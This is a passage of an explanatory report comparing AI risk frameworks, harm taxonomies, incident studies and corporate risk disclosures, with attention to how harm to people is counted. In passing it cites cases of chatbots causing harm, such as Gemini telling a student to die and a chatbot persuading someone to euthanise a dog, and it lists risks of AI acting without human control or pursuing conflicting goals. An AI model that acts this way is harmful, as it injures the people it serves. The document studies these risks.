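An organisation that follows the framework still has to compare AI risks with its other risks, such as a strike or a flooded warehouse. NIST advises organisations to include AI risks in enterprise risk management, the process by which senior managers oversee all of an organisation's risks. In October 2026 it published *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide to including such risks in this process. Teams keep risk registers, running lists of the risks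 to their own systems, and the organisation combines these into a single profile for its leaders.

The combined profile needs a common scale. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that the approach lets organisations express technology risks, including AI, cybersecurity and privacy risks, in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". Executives can then compare them with non-technical risks and allocate resources.

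A hypothetical example shows how this could alter priorities. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives wrong dosage advice that seriously injures five patients a year, two of whom win $500,000 each in court. It also wrongly reassures 50 patients, who get treatment late and are just as badly hurt, but none can prove that the chatbot caused the delay. False reassurance injures ten times as many people, but the hospital's only financial loss is the $1 million it pays for dosage errors.

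The harm to the 50 patients could count as harm to the organization's "mission". A hospital exists to treat people, so late treatment is a failure of its mission even if nobody sues, and a public health agency could reason the same way. A company whose mission is to sell software would include the harm in its profile only if it could damage the company's reputation, which requires somebody to find out about it.

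An organisation could follow both this guidance and the AI framework. The AI team would record harm to patients, then express it in dollars for the people who control the budget. The guidance would give some official support to the head of a safety team who writes about lawsuits because finance directors respond to them. The risk is that the dollar figure leaves out information about the harm. A careful team could report the number of injured patients alongside it, and nothing in NIST's announcement discourages that. The guidance is still a draft, open for comments until 7 December 2026.

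### The revision of the NIST framework

The framework's coverage of harm to people may soon shrink for reasons unrelated to liability. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST states in notices above the online text of its *Executive Summary* (2023) and *Framing Risk* (2023) that a revision is in progress, and the first notice also reports the White House's instruction. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work, and a programme page it updated on 30 September 2026 mentions no new version.

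No public draft of the revision appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. NIST has continued to build on it, and the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, announces an April 2026 concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure.

Following the instruction literally would remove little from the framework. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" don't appear in its main chapters. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear mainly in a Govern category about the makeup of the teams that make risk decisions. Removing that category would affect who assesses harms more than which harms they assess.

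The Generative AI Profile could lose more if the White House's instruction extends to it. Its entry on information integrity is largely about misinformation and its deliberate form, disinformation. Read broadly, the instruction might also cover the entries on bias and environmental impacts. These three entries include two of the seven that mention harm to people and the only one on ecosystems. Losing them would probably matter more than any change of wording, because a compliance officer working through the profile can still test a badly described risk but has no prompt to test one that isn't listed.

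Finding the new version may also require a new search term. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later, an executive order instructed federal agencies to use the term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order applies the new name to whatever the existing statute defines as artificial intelligence, and found some agencies using both terms on the same page. That definition may change, since the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). NIST has begun to adopt the term, and its October announcement on enterprise risk lists "super intelligence" where it would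 once have listed AI. For now only the wording has changed, so a comparison of old and new lists should ignore it.

### Two definitions of risk in Europe

In Europe, the disagreement extends to how risk is defined. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, an undated post by Leone de Castris, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, distinguishes an "organisational" approach from a "product safety" approach.

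The organisational approach comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards that companies use worldwide. Its general risk management standard, ISO 31000, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. An effect can be good or bad, so a risk can be an opportunity. Two AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management, are consistent with ISO 31000.

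The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, takes the product safety approach. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Leone de Castris summarises harm under the Act as damage to health, property or the environment, or interference with people's fundamental rights. The definition does not refer to an organisation's objectives. ISO has used the same formula in its own guide for writing safety standards, so definitions of risk differ within ISO as well as between ISO and the EU.

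Some users might be unable to stop talking to a companion chatbot. If the company's objective is to increase the time people spend with it, then under the organisational definition heavy use is a good outcome, and becomes a threat only when it endangers another objective, such as avoiding lawsuits. Under the AI Act's definition, the assessor has to ask how likely the chatbot is to damage users' health and how serious the damage would be, regardless of revenue. Leone de Castris mentions similar systems, which are technically sound and profitable but cause psychological harm such as addiction.

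Under the ISO definition, an organisation chooses its own objectives and can include the safety of its users. Most companies also aim to obey the law, so any harm that the law forbids will eventually affect their objectives. A conscientious company could therefore reach the same assessment under either definition. But under the ISO definition, the harm counts only because the company has adopted the relevant objective, and a company can drop an objective, which makes the definition a weak basis for a law meant to protect people from companies unwilling to consider their safety.

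The product safety definition also has gaps. Some of the harms on IBM's list, such as the loss of cultural diversity or students using AI to avoid learning, don't fit easily under health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. An organisation with broad social objectives might count them even though an assessor using the Act's definition would not.

Leone de Castris places NIST on the organisational side, which is debatable. NIST's formula of probability and magnitude is very close to the Act's, and its list of possible victims begins with individuals. But like ISO, NIST leaves the organisation in control of how it responds to risk. It borrows ISO's description of risk management as activities to "direct and control an organization", and it lets that organisation set the tolerance. Somebody still has to decide how much remaining harm is acceptable, because a definition of harm can't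 settle that by itself.

The two approaches may also lead to different work. Leone de Castris points out that the methods for making a product function as intended can differ from the methods for preventing it from hurting people. He recommends that companies assess both their internal costs (financial, reputational and legal) and the harm to society.

The choice has practical consequences because technical standards are meant to support the Act's implementation. When Leone de Castris wrote, JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, was developing a risk management standard for this purpose. He expected the European standards to adopt the Act's definition. If they do, a company that has built its process around ISO/IEC 23894 can probably keep much of that process, including its registers and review meetings. It would still have to reassess each entry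 for possible harm to a person's health, safety or rights, including entries it had recorded as opportunities.

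## How do academic harm taxonomies differ?

Academic taxonomies list far more harms to people than NIST's framework does, which makes them more useful for checking whether a company's risk register covers such harms. Some of their entries describe a way a model can cause harm, while others describe an injury regardless of its cause. This difference affects how easily anyone could turn an entry into a test.

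"Academic" is a loose label here, because employees of Google or DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, wrote or co-wrote three of the five lists below, and Meta helped fund a fourth.

### Risks that begin with the model

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues describe 21 risks in six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. They collected risks from civil society groups, news reports and research in fields as different as linguistics and gender studies, and added some from their own experience.

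Each area has a mechanism and a set of possible harms. For misinformation, the mechanism is a model giving a high probability to false or poor information, and the harms include deception, material harm and a wider loss of trust. Bad medical advice has its own entry, which would cover the woman with failing kidneys. Weidinger and colleagues also label each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". Their summaries of the six areas don't mention a company's losses.

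The mechanism can help a tester decide what to look for first. In the entry on stereotypes, for example, Weidinger and colleagues explain that some stereotypes appear in a single answer and others only across many. One fantasy story with a male villain is unremarkable, but a model that never writes a female villain is biased, and a tester who judged stories one at a time would miss this. They also cite several existing benchmarks for stereotypes, and a study in which GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. They leave the question of how low such a figure should be to future research, under the heading of when a model is "fair enough".

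Academic harm taxonomies leave out risks that depend on a specific application. This is reasonable in a paper about language models in general, but a hospital that wants to offer patients a dosage chatbot has to analyze those risks itself.

### Shelby's five kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) begins with the people affected. It defines harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use in the world, a definition that hardly applies to harm to a company. Sociotechnical harms come from a technology and the society around it together, as when a hiring tool learns from decades of biased hiring.

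The team reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research. Two researchers recorded how each source described harm, and the team then grouped similar descriptions, usually under the most cited term. This produced five categories.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
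| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources from a disadvantaged group | Recruitment software ranks men's CVs above those of other applicants |
| Quality-of-service | A system works less well for some groups | Speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A woman whose controlling ex-partner keeps turning up wherever she goes finds that someone else is using her car's app |
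| Social system | A system damages society, culture or the environment on a large scale | Automated accounts spread propaganda and make a fringe opinion look popular |

Quality-of-service harm is already close to being a metric, because a tester can run the system for each group and compare the error rates, as the speech recognition study did. The last two categories are much harder to test because they are so broad. Shelby and colleagues started with 134 kinds of harm for these two and 35 for the first three. One subtype of interpersonal harm, "diminished health and well-being", covers car crashes, incorrect health inferences and the distress of someone who kept seeing adverts for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. The overdose would probably belong there too, and no single test could cover them all.

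All five categories describe harm to people, so framing can't explain why one is so much easier to measure than another. Shelby and colleagues offer no "normative guidance" on how to evaluate harms, and they warn against relying on the taxonomy alone to calculate how much harm a system does.

### A list meant for the public

Most taxonomies are hard for people outside the field to understand. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) is meant for journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens to use. More than 25 volunteers worked on it without funding from companies or governments. They drew on earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and over 1,500 incidents and issues in the public AIAAIC repository.

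The taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. The volunteers separated harms from causes, so "loss of life" is the same entry whether a chatbot or a driverless car caused it. To test the definitions, they classified 39 incidents over nine rounds and revised the wording after reviewing their disagreements. They had not yet tested the taxonomy with anyone outside the working group, which is an important omission because it is meant for the public.

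A human-centred list can still include harm to companies. One of the nine types is reputational harm, and another covers "strategic, operational, legal or financial harm to a business". The definition of psychological harm includes an organisation's mental health.

The four-way coding of IBM's and NIST's lists would count such entries as mentioning harm to business. But Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as damage to third parties, which fits a firm defrauded with a cloned voice better than a firm fined for its own chatbot's mistakes. Both firms lose money, but only the second faces liability for harm it caused, and the coding doesn't distinguish between them. This matters little for IBM's 2024 list, where the stock sentence was explicitly about legal consequences, but on academic lists the coding would overstate how common liability framing is.

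### Who was harmed in 499 incidents

Publicly reported incidents can also show which harms have happened, and to whom. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) draws on 499 incidents from AIAAIC and a similar collection, the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded each incident for the kind of output involved, who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

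Most incidents harmed people or organisations that were not using the system. Victims included the subjects of deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) and companies whose staff had followed a fake executive's instructions. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (about 40%) and hallucination to 56 (about 11%). Hallucination was the most frequent source of harm to those who used, built or deployed the system.

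This is a problem for any company that relies on warnings, because a disclaimer reaches only the person who reads the chatbot's answer. The subject of a pornographic deepfake never sees the notice on the software used to make it. Li and colleagues make the same point about safety labels. They add that developers have little incentive to consider people outside the system, because those people often have only slow and indirect ways to seek redress, such as suing a developer over its data collection.

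The finding depends partly on which incidents get reported and how the researchers coded them. Deepfakes make good news stories, but a gradual loss of critical thinking rarely gets reported as an incident because it doesn't happen on a particular date. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the size of the group affected. That rule favours harm to society over harm to a single user. When a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

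An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite, that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible given how many of their cases involve deepfakes. But the earlier study used language models to classify the incidents, which may account for some of the difference.

### What people complain about on Reddit

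*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by researchers from Google and the University of Edinburgh, presents a taxonomy based on people's own accounts. The researchers began with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They excluded comments because their data included only some of them.

A Google language model first picked out about 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm from AI, or serious anxiety about it. It then reduced them to short phrases such as "API token leaks", merged similar phrases and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers did not give it an existing taxonomy. They checked samples by hand at several stages. In one sample of 50 posts that the model had flagged as describing AI harm, about 15 did not.

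Academics and corporate lawyers could easily overlook some of the resulting entries. One is the absence of human recourse, where people can't get past automated support to reach someone who could fix their problem. This was common enough on Reddit to become a separate harm, and the model assigned 22,796 posts to it. Shelby and colleagues mention people's inability to contest a decision, but only as something that makes algorithmic profiling worse.

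Another entry, with 8,477 posts, is grief over an AI companion that a company has changed or withdrawn. These posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this entry in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. The new list also has entries for gig workers whose pay depends on opaque algorithms and for people banned from their accounts by mistake.

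Rowe and colleagues compared their list with the 24 subcategories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from many earlier lists, and judged that theirs fully covered 13 and partly covered eight. It missed environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some posts discussed these subjects, but too few for the list to include them. People are less likely to notice how much water a data centre used to answer their question than to notice that they have lost access to an account. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

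More than 70% of the Reddit posts described harm to the person writing, whereas most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed someone who wasn't using the system. Both results can be right, because journalists write about deepfakes of politicians, while people post on Reddit about what happened to them. A company that used only one of these sources would get a skewed view of who needs protection.

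The counts are also a poor guide to priorities. The model assigned 99,458 posts to minor annoyances and 5,393 to severe mental health crises and self-harm, about 18 to one. A safety team that divided its budget in that proportion would spend far too little on the severe harms. The model also recorded how serious each post's author seemed to think the harm was, which could support a better ranking, but the published category totals don't take this into account.

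### Do these lists speak for users?

Most academic taxonomies reflect the concerns of other researchers more directly than those of users. Of the 14 earlier taxonomies that Li and colleagues summarise, eight relied at least partly on reviews of existing literature. One, AIR 2024, came from government and company policies. Only the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues had the general public among its intended readers.

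Researchers also borrow from one another's lists. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper on the MIT database, started from a later version of Weidinger's taxonomy, partly because it was among the most cited. Researchers reuse individual examples too. Weidinger and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues with the observation that the phrase "women doctors" implies that doctors are normally men. Shelby and colleagues then use it as their example of stereotyping, quoting the later version of Weidinger's taxonomy. The observation's appearance in three papers therefore doesn't amount to three independent pieces of evidence. Harms that nobody has published can't be added to a list through this kind of borrowing.

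Some of these papers do include users' own words, taken from other studies. Shelby and colleagues quote people from earlier interview studies, including one who has to change how they speak before a voice assistant will understand them. The researchers also acknowledge that their sources are mostly Western and in English, and that they left out the work of community campaigners.

Even the Reddit taxonomy doesn't define harms in users' own words, because a language model wrote the definitions. Only four of the 47 subcategories name organisations among the victims, but the one on copyrighted code mentions "severe copyright lawsuits, legal liability, and compliance breaches", which sounds more like IBM's wording in 2024 than a Reddit user's.

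### What a deployer could fairly say against them

Suppose the manager of a hospital's dosage chatbot consults Abercrombie's list. She finds loss of life, deteriorating health and over-reliance, which all apply but which she probably already knew about. She still doesn't know which drugs to ask the chatbot about or how many wrong answers are too many. The study that scored chatbot answers for 100 geriatric patients would be far more useful to her than any of these taxonomies.

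The taxonomies also give readers little guidance on where to start. NIST defines risk in terms of probability and magnitude, but the taxonomies generally provide neither. The incident and Reddit studies do provide counts, but turning a count of incidents into a probability also requires knowing how many people used the systems without being harmed.

Some entries in these taxonomies are beyond a deployer's control. A hospital, for example, can't stop strangers from making deepfakes with other software or change how a developer collected its training data. Li and colleagues record whether a failure arose in a system's design, development, release or use, which helps a deployer identify such entries. Abercrombie and colleagues removed causes to make their list work for any technology, so a deployer can't easily tell which entries are hers to fix.

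Finally, she might complain that a list of harms ignores what patients would lose without the chatbot. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't weigh benefits against risks. They also warn that reducing one harm can increase another. For example, filtering toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups.

The complaint about benefits is the easiest to answer, since a list of side effects is useful even though it isn't enough to decide whether to take the drug. Shelby and colleagues also intended their taxonomy to supplement an organisation's existing process, and they say people anticipate harms best when they have a particular use in mind. The taxonomy might well prompt the manager to compare error rates between groups of patients, which she might not otherwise do.

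The objection about measurement is harder to dismiss, because most of these academic taxonomies stop well short of a metric even though they describe harm to people almost throughout. Describing a harm in terms of people's welfare is therefore not enough to get it measured. Even if IBM rewrote its reidentification entry in Shelby's terms, a compliance officer would still have to work out how to test for it.

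## Do the lists give priority to different harms?

A company that can't test for every harm has to decide which to test for first. An entry's wording is a poor guide to the harm's priority, since even NIST's entry on weapons doesn't mention a victim.

Most of the lists have no explicit ranking. NIST's 12 generative AI risks are in alphabetical order, and IBM's tags indicate how new a risk is, not how serious. Readers have to infer priority from other features, such as whether a harm appears at all and how finely a list divides it. A harm with six entries will probably get more attention than one that shares an entry with four others. Severity ratings would be better evidence, but few lists have them. Required actions are probably the best evidence, because they cost money and a regulator can check whether a company has taken them.

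A document's mentions of risks and its mandatory requirements can suggest different priorities. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) identifies 23 categories of risk in the EU's data protection law and AI Act, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. Counting mentions would greatly overstate how much the Act requires.

### What governments and companies each leave out

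Zeng and colleagues built their taxonomy, AIR 2024, from eight government documents from the EU, the US and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They read every line without using language models and sorted the risks into 314 detailed categories, which they grouped into 45 broader ones. They then combined the company policies into 13 sets and compared these with the broader categories.

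All 13 sets mention privacy violations, harassment and criminal activity. None mentions disempowering workers, a category that covers weaker workers' rights, worse jobs, excessive surveillance and harmful disruption to employment. But that category comes only from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU and Chinese documents don't include it either, so the omission is weak evidence that governments in general care more about workers than companies do.

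All three governments mention two other harms that many company policies omit. The only companies that mention unfair market practices are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu, and six of the 13 sets of company policies mention AI systems that operate unsafely without human control.

Governments also leave out some harms. Zeng and colleagues give self-harm as an example of a risk that companies mention but government documents often lack the detail to address. They find neither self-harm nor hateful content among the broad groups of risk in the US order. The company policies contain more categories than the government documents do.

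The company documents are mostly acceptable use policies and terms of service, which set out what customers may not do with a model. Zeng and colleagues chose them to compare what companies and governments prohibit, and left out the policies developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A developer can forbid customers from harassing people, but it can't sensibly forbid an economy-wide loss of jobs or tell a lonely user not to become attached to a chatbot. Such harms may therefore be missing because of what the documents are for, not because companies are indifferent to them. This explanation is less convincing for worker surveillance, because a developer could prohibit employers from using a model for it.

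Copyright helps test whether fear of lawsuits determines what goes into these policies. The *New York Times* had already sued OpenAI when Zeng and colleagues published their paper, yet only seven of the 13 sets mention the category that includes intellectual property. If fear of lawsuits alone determined their contents, more sets would probably mention it. However, the lawsuit was largely about OpenAI's own use of articles as training data, which a rule for customers wouldn't address. A general ban on illegal activity could also cover customers who infringe copyright.

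Legal thinking is easier to see in the treatment of medical advice, which AIR 2024 places under "advice in heavily regulated industries". OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, and one of Google's policies prohibited practising medicine without a licence. China's rules on generative AI mention medical information services as a sensitive use. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies cover more than 90% of the risk categories in those rules, but not this one. Zeng and colleagues instead found disclaimers under which users "bear all risks" of using the service. If the woman with failing kidneys had asked one of these chatbots about her dose, the terms would have made her bear the risk of a wrong answer. It isn't clear from the terms whether either company tested for wrong doses.

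### Why "legal and rights" risks fill almost half of AIR 2024

The largest of AIR 2024's four top-level groups is "Legal & Rights-Related Risks", with 145 of the 314 categories (46%). It consists of discrimination, privacy violations, criminal activity and violations of fundamental rights. Most of these are harms to people, not fines or lawsuits as the name suggests, so the size of the group is not evidence of liability framing.

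The number of categories is not good evidence of priority either, because Zeng and colleagues produced most of them by combining lists. For discrimination, they combined 20 protected characteristics, such as race and pregnancy, with each type of discriminatory activity. This gave 60 categories, which implies three types of activity. For privacy, they combined types of violation with types of sensitive data, which gave 72. Only 13 of the 145 categories are about anything else.

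Listing the 20 characteristics and three activities separately would have given discrimination 23 categories instead of 60, without changing what the taxonomy covers. The longer list does help testers remember that a model might mishandle health data but not location data. It could also affect how many questions each harm gets in AIR-Bench, a test set based on the same categories.

### What most frameworks include

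*The AI risk repository* draws on many more lists. The March 2026 version of the MIT database contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into 24 types. The average framework covers eight of these types, and none covers all 24.

Five types of risk appear in more than half of the frameworks: discrimination (63%), weapons and cyberattacks (60%), privacy (56%), unreliable systems (56%), and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (51%). The rarest are the welfare of AI systems (3%), risks from several AI systems interacting (7%), unequal performance across groups (16%), and damage to the information ecosystem (16%). Over-reliance, which the MIT team defines as including emotional dependence, appears in 33%.

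A low figure doesn't necessarily mean researchers neglect a harm. The MIT team excluded lists that cover only one category of risk or one sector, which would rule out a specialist taxonomy of psychological harm. The database also has no information on how likely or severe each risk is.

The MIT team's tables show which types of risk each framework covers, though they don't separate industry frameworks from academic ones. IBM's atlas covers 16 of the 24 types, more than Weidinger's and Abercrombie's taxonomies (13 each) or Shelby's and NIST's (10 each). A vendor's list can therefore be broader than academic ones, but it may still omit the most serious risks.

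### Companies compared with experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, come closest to comparing industry's priorities with an independent ranking. They studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies, using 539 public documents. A language model coded passages for whether the company acknowledged any of the 24 types of risk, and people checked the results. In a companion study, 272 experts rated how severe the harm from each type was likely to be between 2025 and 2030.

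The table shows the five risks that companies acknowledged most and the five that experts rated most severe. One risk is in both groups. The first column of figures comes from *The AI risk repository*.

| Risk | Share of the 74 frameworks | Companies' top five | Experts' top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 63% | Yes | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | Yes | No |
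| Fraud and scams | 37% | Yes | No |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 32% | Yes | No |
| Concentration of power | 41% | No | Yes |
| False information | 37% | No | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | No | Yes |
| Racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety | 21% | No | Yes |

The five risks that companies acknowledged most often made up more than half of all acknowledgements, while almost no company acknowledged racing to develop AI, dangerous capabilities or the concentration of power. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged that an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

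Liability could explain some of this. Laws on discrimination, fraud and privacy are older than chatbots and often give victims a way to sue, but it is hard to sue over a race between developers. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about deskilling and addiction as overlooked harms, also argues that risks covered by regulation are likely to get priority. It lists this as one of several causes and describes the list as heavily based on perception.

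But the companies' top five risks also appear in more of the 74 frameworks than the experts' top five do, at an average of 50% compared with 37%. Most of these frameworks are journal articles, preprints or conference papers, and academics have little reason to fear a lawsuit over a chatbot, so something besides liability probably contributes to the difference. Discrimination and privacy may simply have a longer record of documented cases.

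Another possibility is that academics take their priorities from industry. *Brainrot* argues this, citing industry's money, computing power and ability to hire researchers. If it is right, academic lists are a poor standard for judging company lists, because both would have the same gaps.

Companies and experts were also answering different questions. A retailer describes risks connected with its own business, while the experts considered harm to the world, including catastrophes that might kill more than a million people. A retailer would have little reason to discuss the race to build advanced AI. That reason for omitting it doesn't apply to the companies in the race, although the sample leaves out several leading developers because they weren't publicly listed.

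Saeri and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it, but no more likely to do so if experts considered companies like them responsible for addressing it. This is what one would expect if companies pay more attention to the risks they face than to the ones they create.

The evidence for a similar bias in IBM's atlas is weak. The MIT team found only one of the experts' top five in it, false information, compared with two each in NIST's and Shelby's lists and three each in Weidinger's and Abercrombie's. But IBM's entry on dangerous use could reasonably count under weapons, which would put IBM level with NIST.

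### Six harms on three lists

Comparing individual harms avoids some of the problems with broad categories. The table compares the March 2025 atlas by Bagehorn and colleagues, NIST's Generative AI Profile and the 2021 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. For each harm, it shows the number of entries in each list and who is listed as harmed.

| Harm | Vendor atlas (67 entries) | Official profile (12 risks) | Academic taxonomy (21 risks) |
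|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Four on intellectual property; no victim stated | One; no victim stated | One, on imitations of creative work; artists and writers |
| Leaked personal data | Six; one mentions harm to the people concerned | One; individuals | Two, on leaking and inferring data; individuals |
| Toxic output | Two; people who see it | Two; users, targets of abuse and the public | One; people exposed to it |
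| Bad medical advice | One, on incomplete advice of any kind; people who act on it | No separate risk, but an example under confabulation; patients, by implication | One, on false or poor information; people who act on it |
| Emotional dependence | None | Part of one; users | Part of one, on treating chatbots as human; users |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | No separate entry, but two on related harms; people who are deceived | One; the public | No separate entry, but loss of trust appears under misinformation; society |

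Leaked personal data makes up a similar share of each list, at 9% of entries for IBM, 8% for NIST and 10% for Weidinger, although IBM has six times as many entries on it as NIST. IBM has separate entries for personal information in training data, in prompts and in a model's output. A single leaked medical record could fall under more than one of them, so the number of entries partly reflects how the technology works.

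Copyright accounts for about 6% of IBM's entries, compared with 8% of NIST's and 5% of Weidinger's. These percentages are rough, particularly for NIST, where a single risk makes up 8% of the list. They don't suggest that IBM treats copyright as unusually important, even though a vendor worried about lawsuits would have an obvious reason to emphasize it. The lists differ more in whom they describe as harmed, since only Weidinger and colleagues mention the artists and writers who might lose income.

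Emotional dependence is the clearest case of a harm missing from IBM's list, where the entry on over-reliance covers misplaced trust but not attachment. The gap doesn't show in the MIT coding, which counts a framework as covering over-reliance even if its entry is only about trust. IBM may have left attachment out because it sells mainly to businesses, which have less use for AI companions than for software that summarises contracts. NIST also covers emotional dependence only briefly, with a mention in the definition and one sentence about "emotional entanglement" in the longer description.

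The lists give priority to different harms, but the differences don't closely follow legal exposure. Companies say little about some of the large-scale harms that worry experts most, and many academic frameworks leave out the same ones. Rewording a list also doesn't necessarily change which harms it includes. After IBM cut the warnings about fines from its list, the list still had no entry for emotional dependence.

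## Which harms to people reach a company's own account of its risks?

A company can write what it likes in a risk atlas, and IBM rewrote most of its own in about a year. Companies whose shares trade in the US have less freedom in their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually filed on Form 10-K. These reports have a section on risk factors, and a company that misleads investors there can face lawsuits and SEC penalties.

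The company must describe a risk if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Risk factors are therefore mostly about harm to the company, and their wording reveals little about anyone's attitude. The company's choice of which harms to people to mention is better evidence of its attitude.

### Financial and impact materiality

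The SEC's test applies financial materiality, the rule that companies must disclose the risks that matter to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) contrast this with impact materiality, under which companies should disclose the harm they do to others even if it never costs them anything. The EU's sustainability reporting standards require companies to disclose both, an approach called double materiality.

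People who favour financial materiality expect most serious harms to affect investors eventually, because victims sue, regulators impose fines and customers leave. The hospital chatbot's false reassurance could be an exception, since it injured more patients than the dosage errors did but cost nothing in court. If a listed company ran the hospital, financial materiality would require it to disclose the dosage errors only if the $1 million in damages mattered to its investors, and might never require it to disclose the false reassurance. Impact materiality would require it to disclose both.

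### What companies write about AI risk

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K forms from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

The researchers then read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms, and sorted them into four kinds of risk: legal (compliance costs, lawsuits and intellectual property), competitive (mostly falling behind rivals), reputational, and societal, which covered everything else. They subdivided societal risk using the MIT database's categories. Legal risk was the most common, followed by competitive, societal and reputational risk. About twice as many sentences concerned legal risk as societal risk.

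Even the societal category overstates how much companies wrote about harm to the public. One of its most common themes was misuse of AI by outsiders, which can harm the company itself. For example, the energy technology company Baker Hughes warned that attackers were using AI, but the victim in that case would be Baker Hughes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing in the sample on AI's environmental harm, worker displacement or damage to the information ecosystem.

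An article in the National Law Review reports that reputation is the AI risk S&P 500 companies cite most often, at 38%. The academics' ranking differs, but they counted sentences, while the article counts companies. If a company mentions its reputation once and then spends two pages on regulation, the article's method counts both risks equally, while the academics' method gives regulation far more weight.

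*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 British annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports described AI risks in a way the paper counted as substantive, with a specific mechanism and a concrete response. Just seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm that AI had already caused.

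### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues started with incidents, because counting mentions can't show whether companies leave out harms that happen. From three public databases, they collected 9,001 incidents dated January 2016 to September 2026. They then collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. The filings included annual and quarterly reports, and the short reports that companies file after major events.

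Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the MIT database's 24 types of risk. The main model's labels closely matched a human coder's on 100 incidents (kappa 0.92) and 100 passages (kappa 0.89). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Most incidents dropped out, usually because no company involved filed with the SEC. The remaining 1,901 had company filings from before and after the harm. For each one, the researchers checked whether the company's risk factors already mentioned that type of risk when the incident began. They then checked whether its next regular filing mentioned that type of risk, or whether the company had reported the incident itself.

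| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before** | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not disclosed before** | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. In one, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about "harmful content" from its AI, so the incident counts as disclosed both before and after it happened. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings contained no matching risk in either year.

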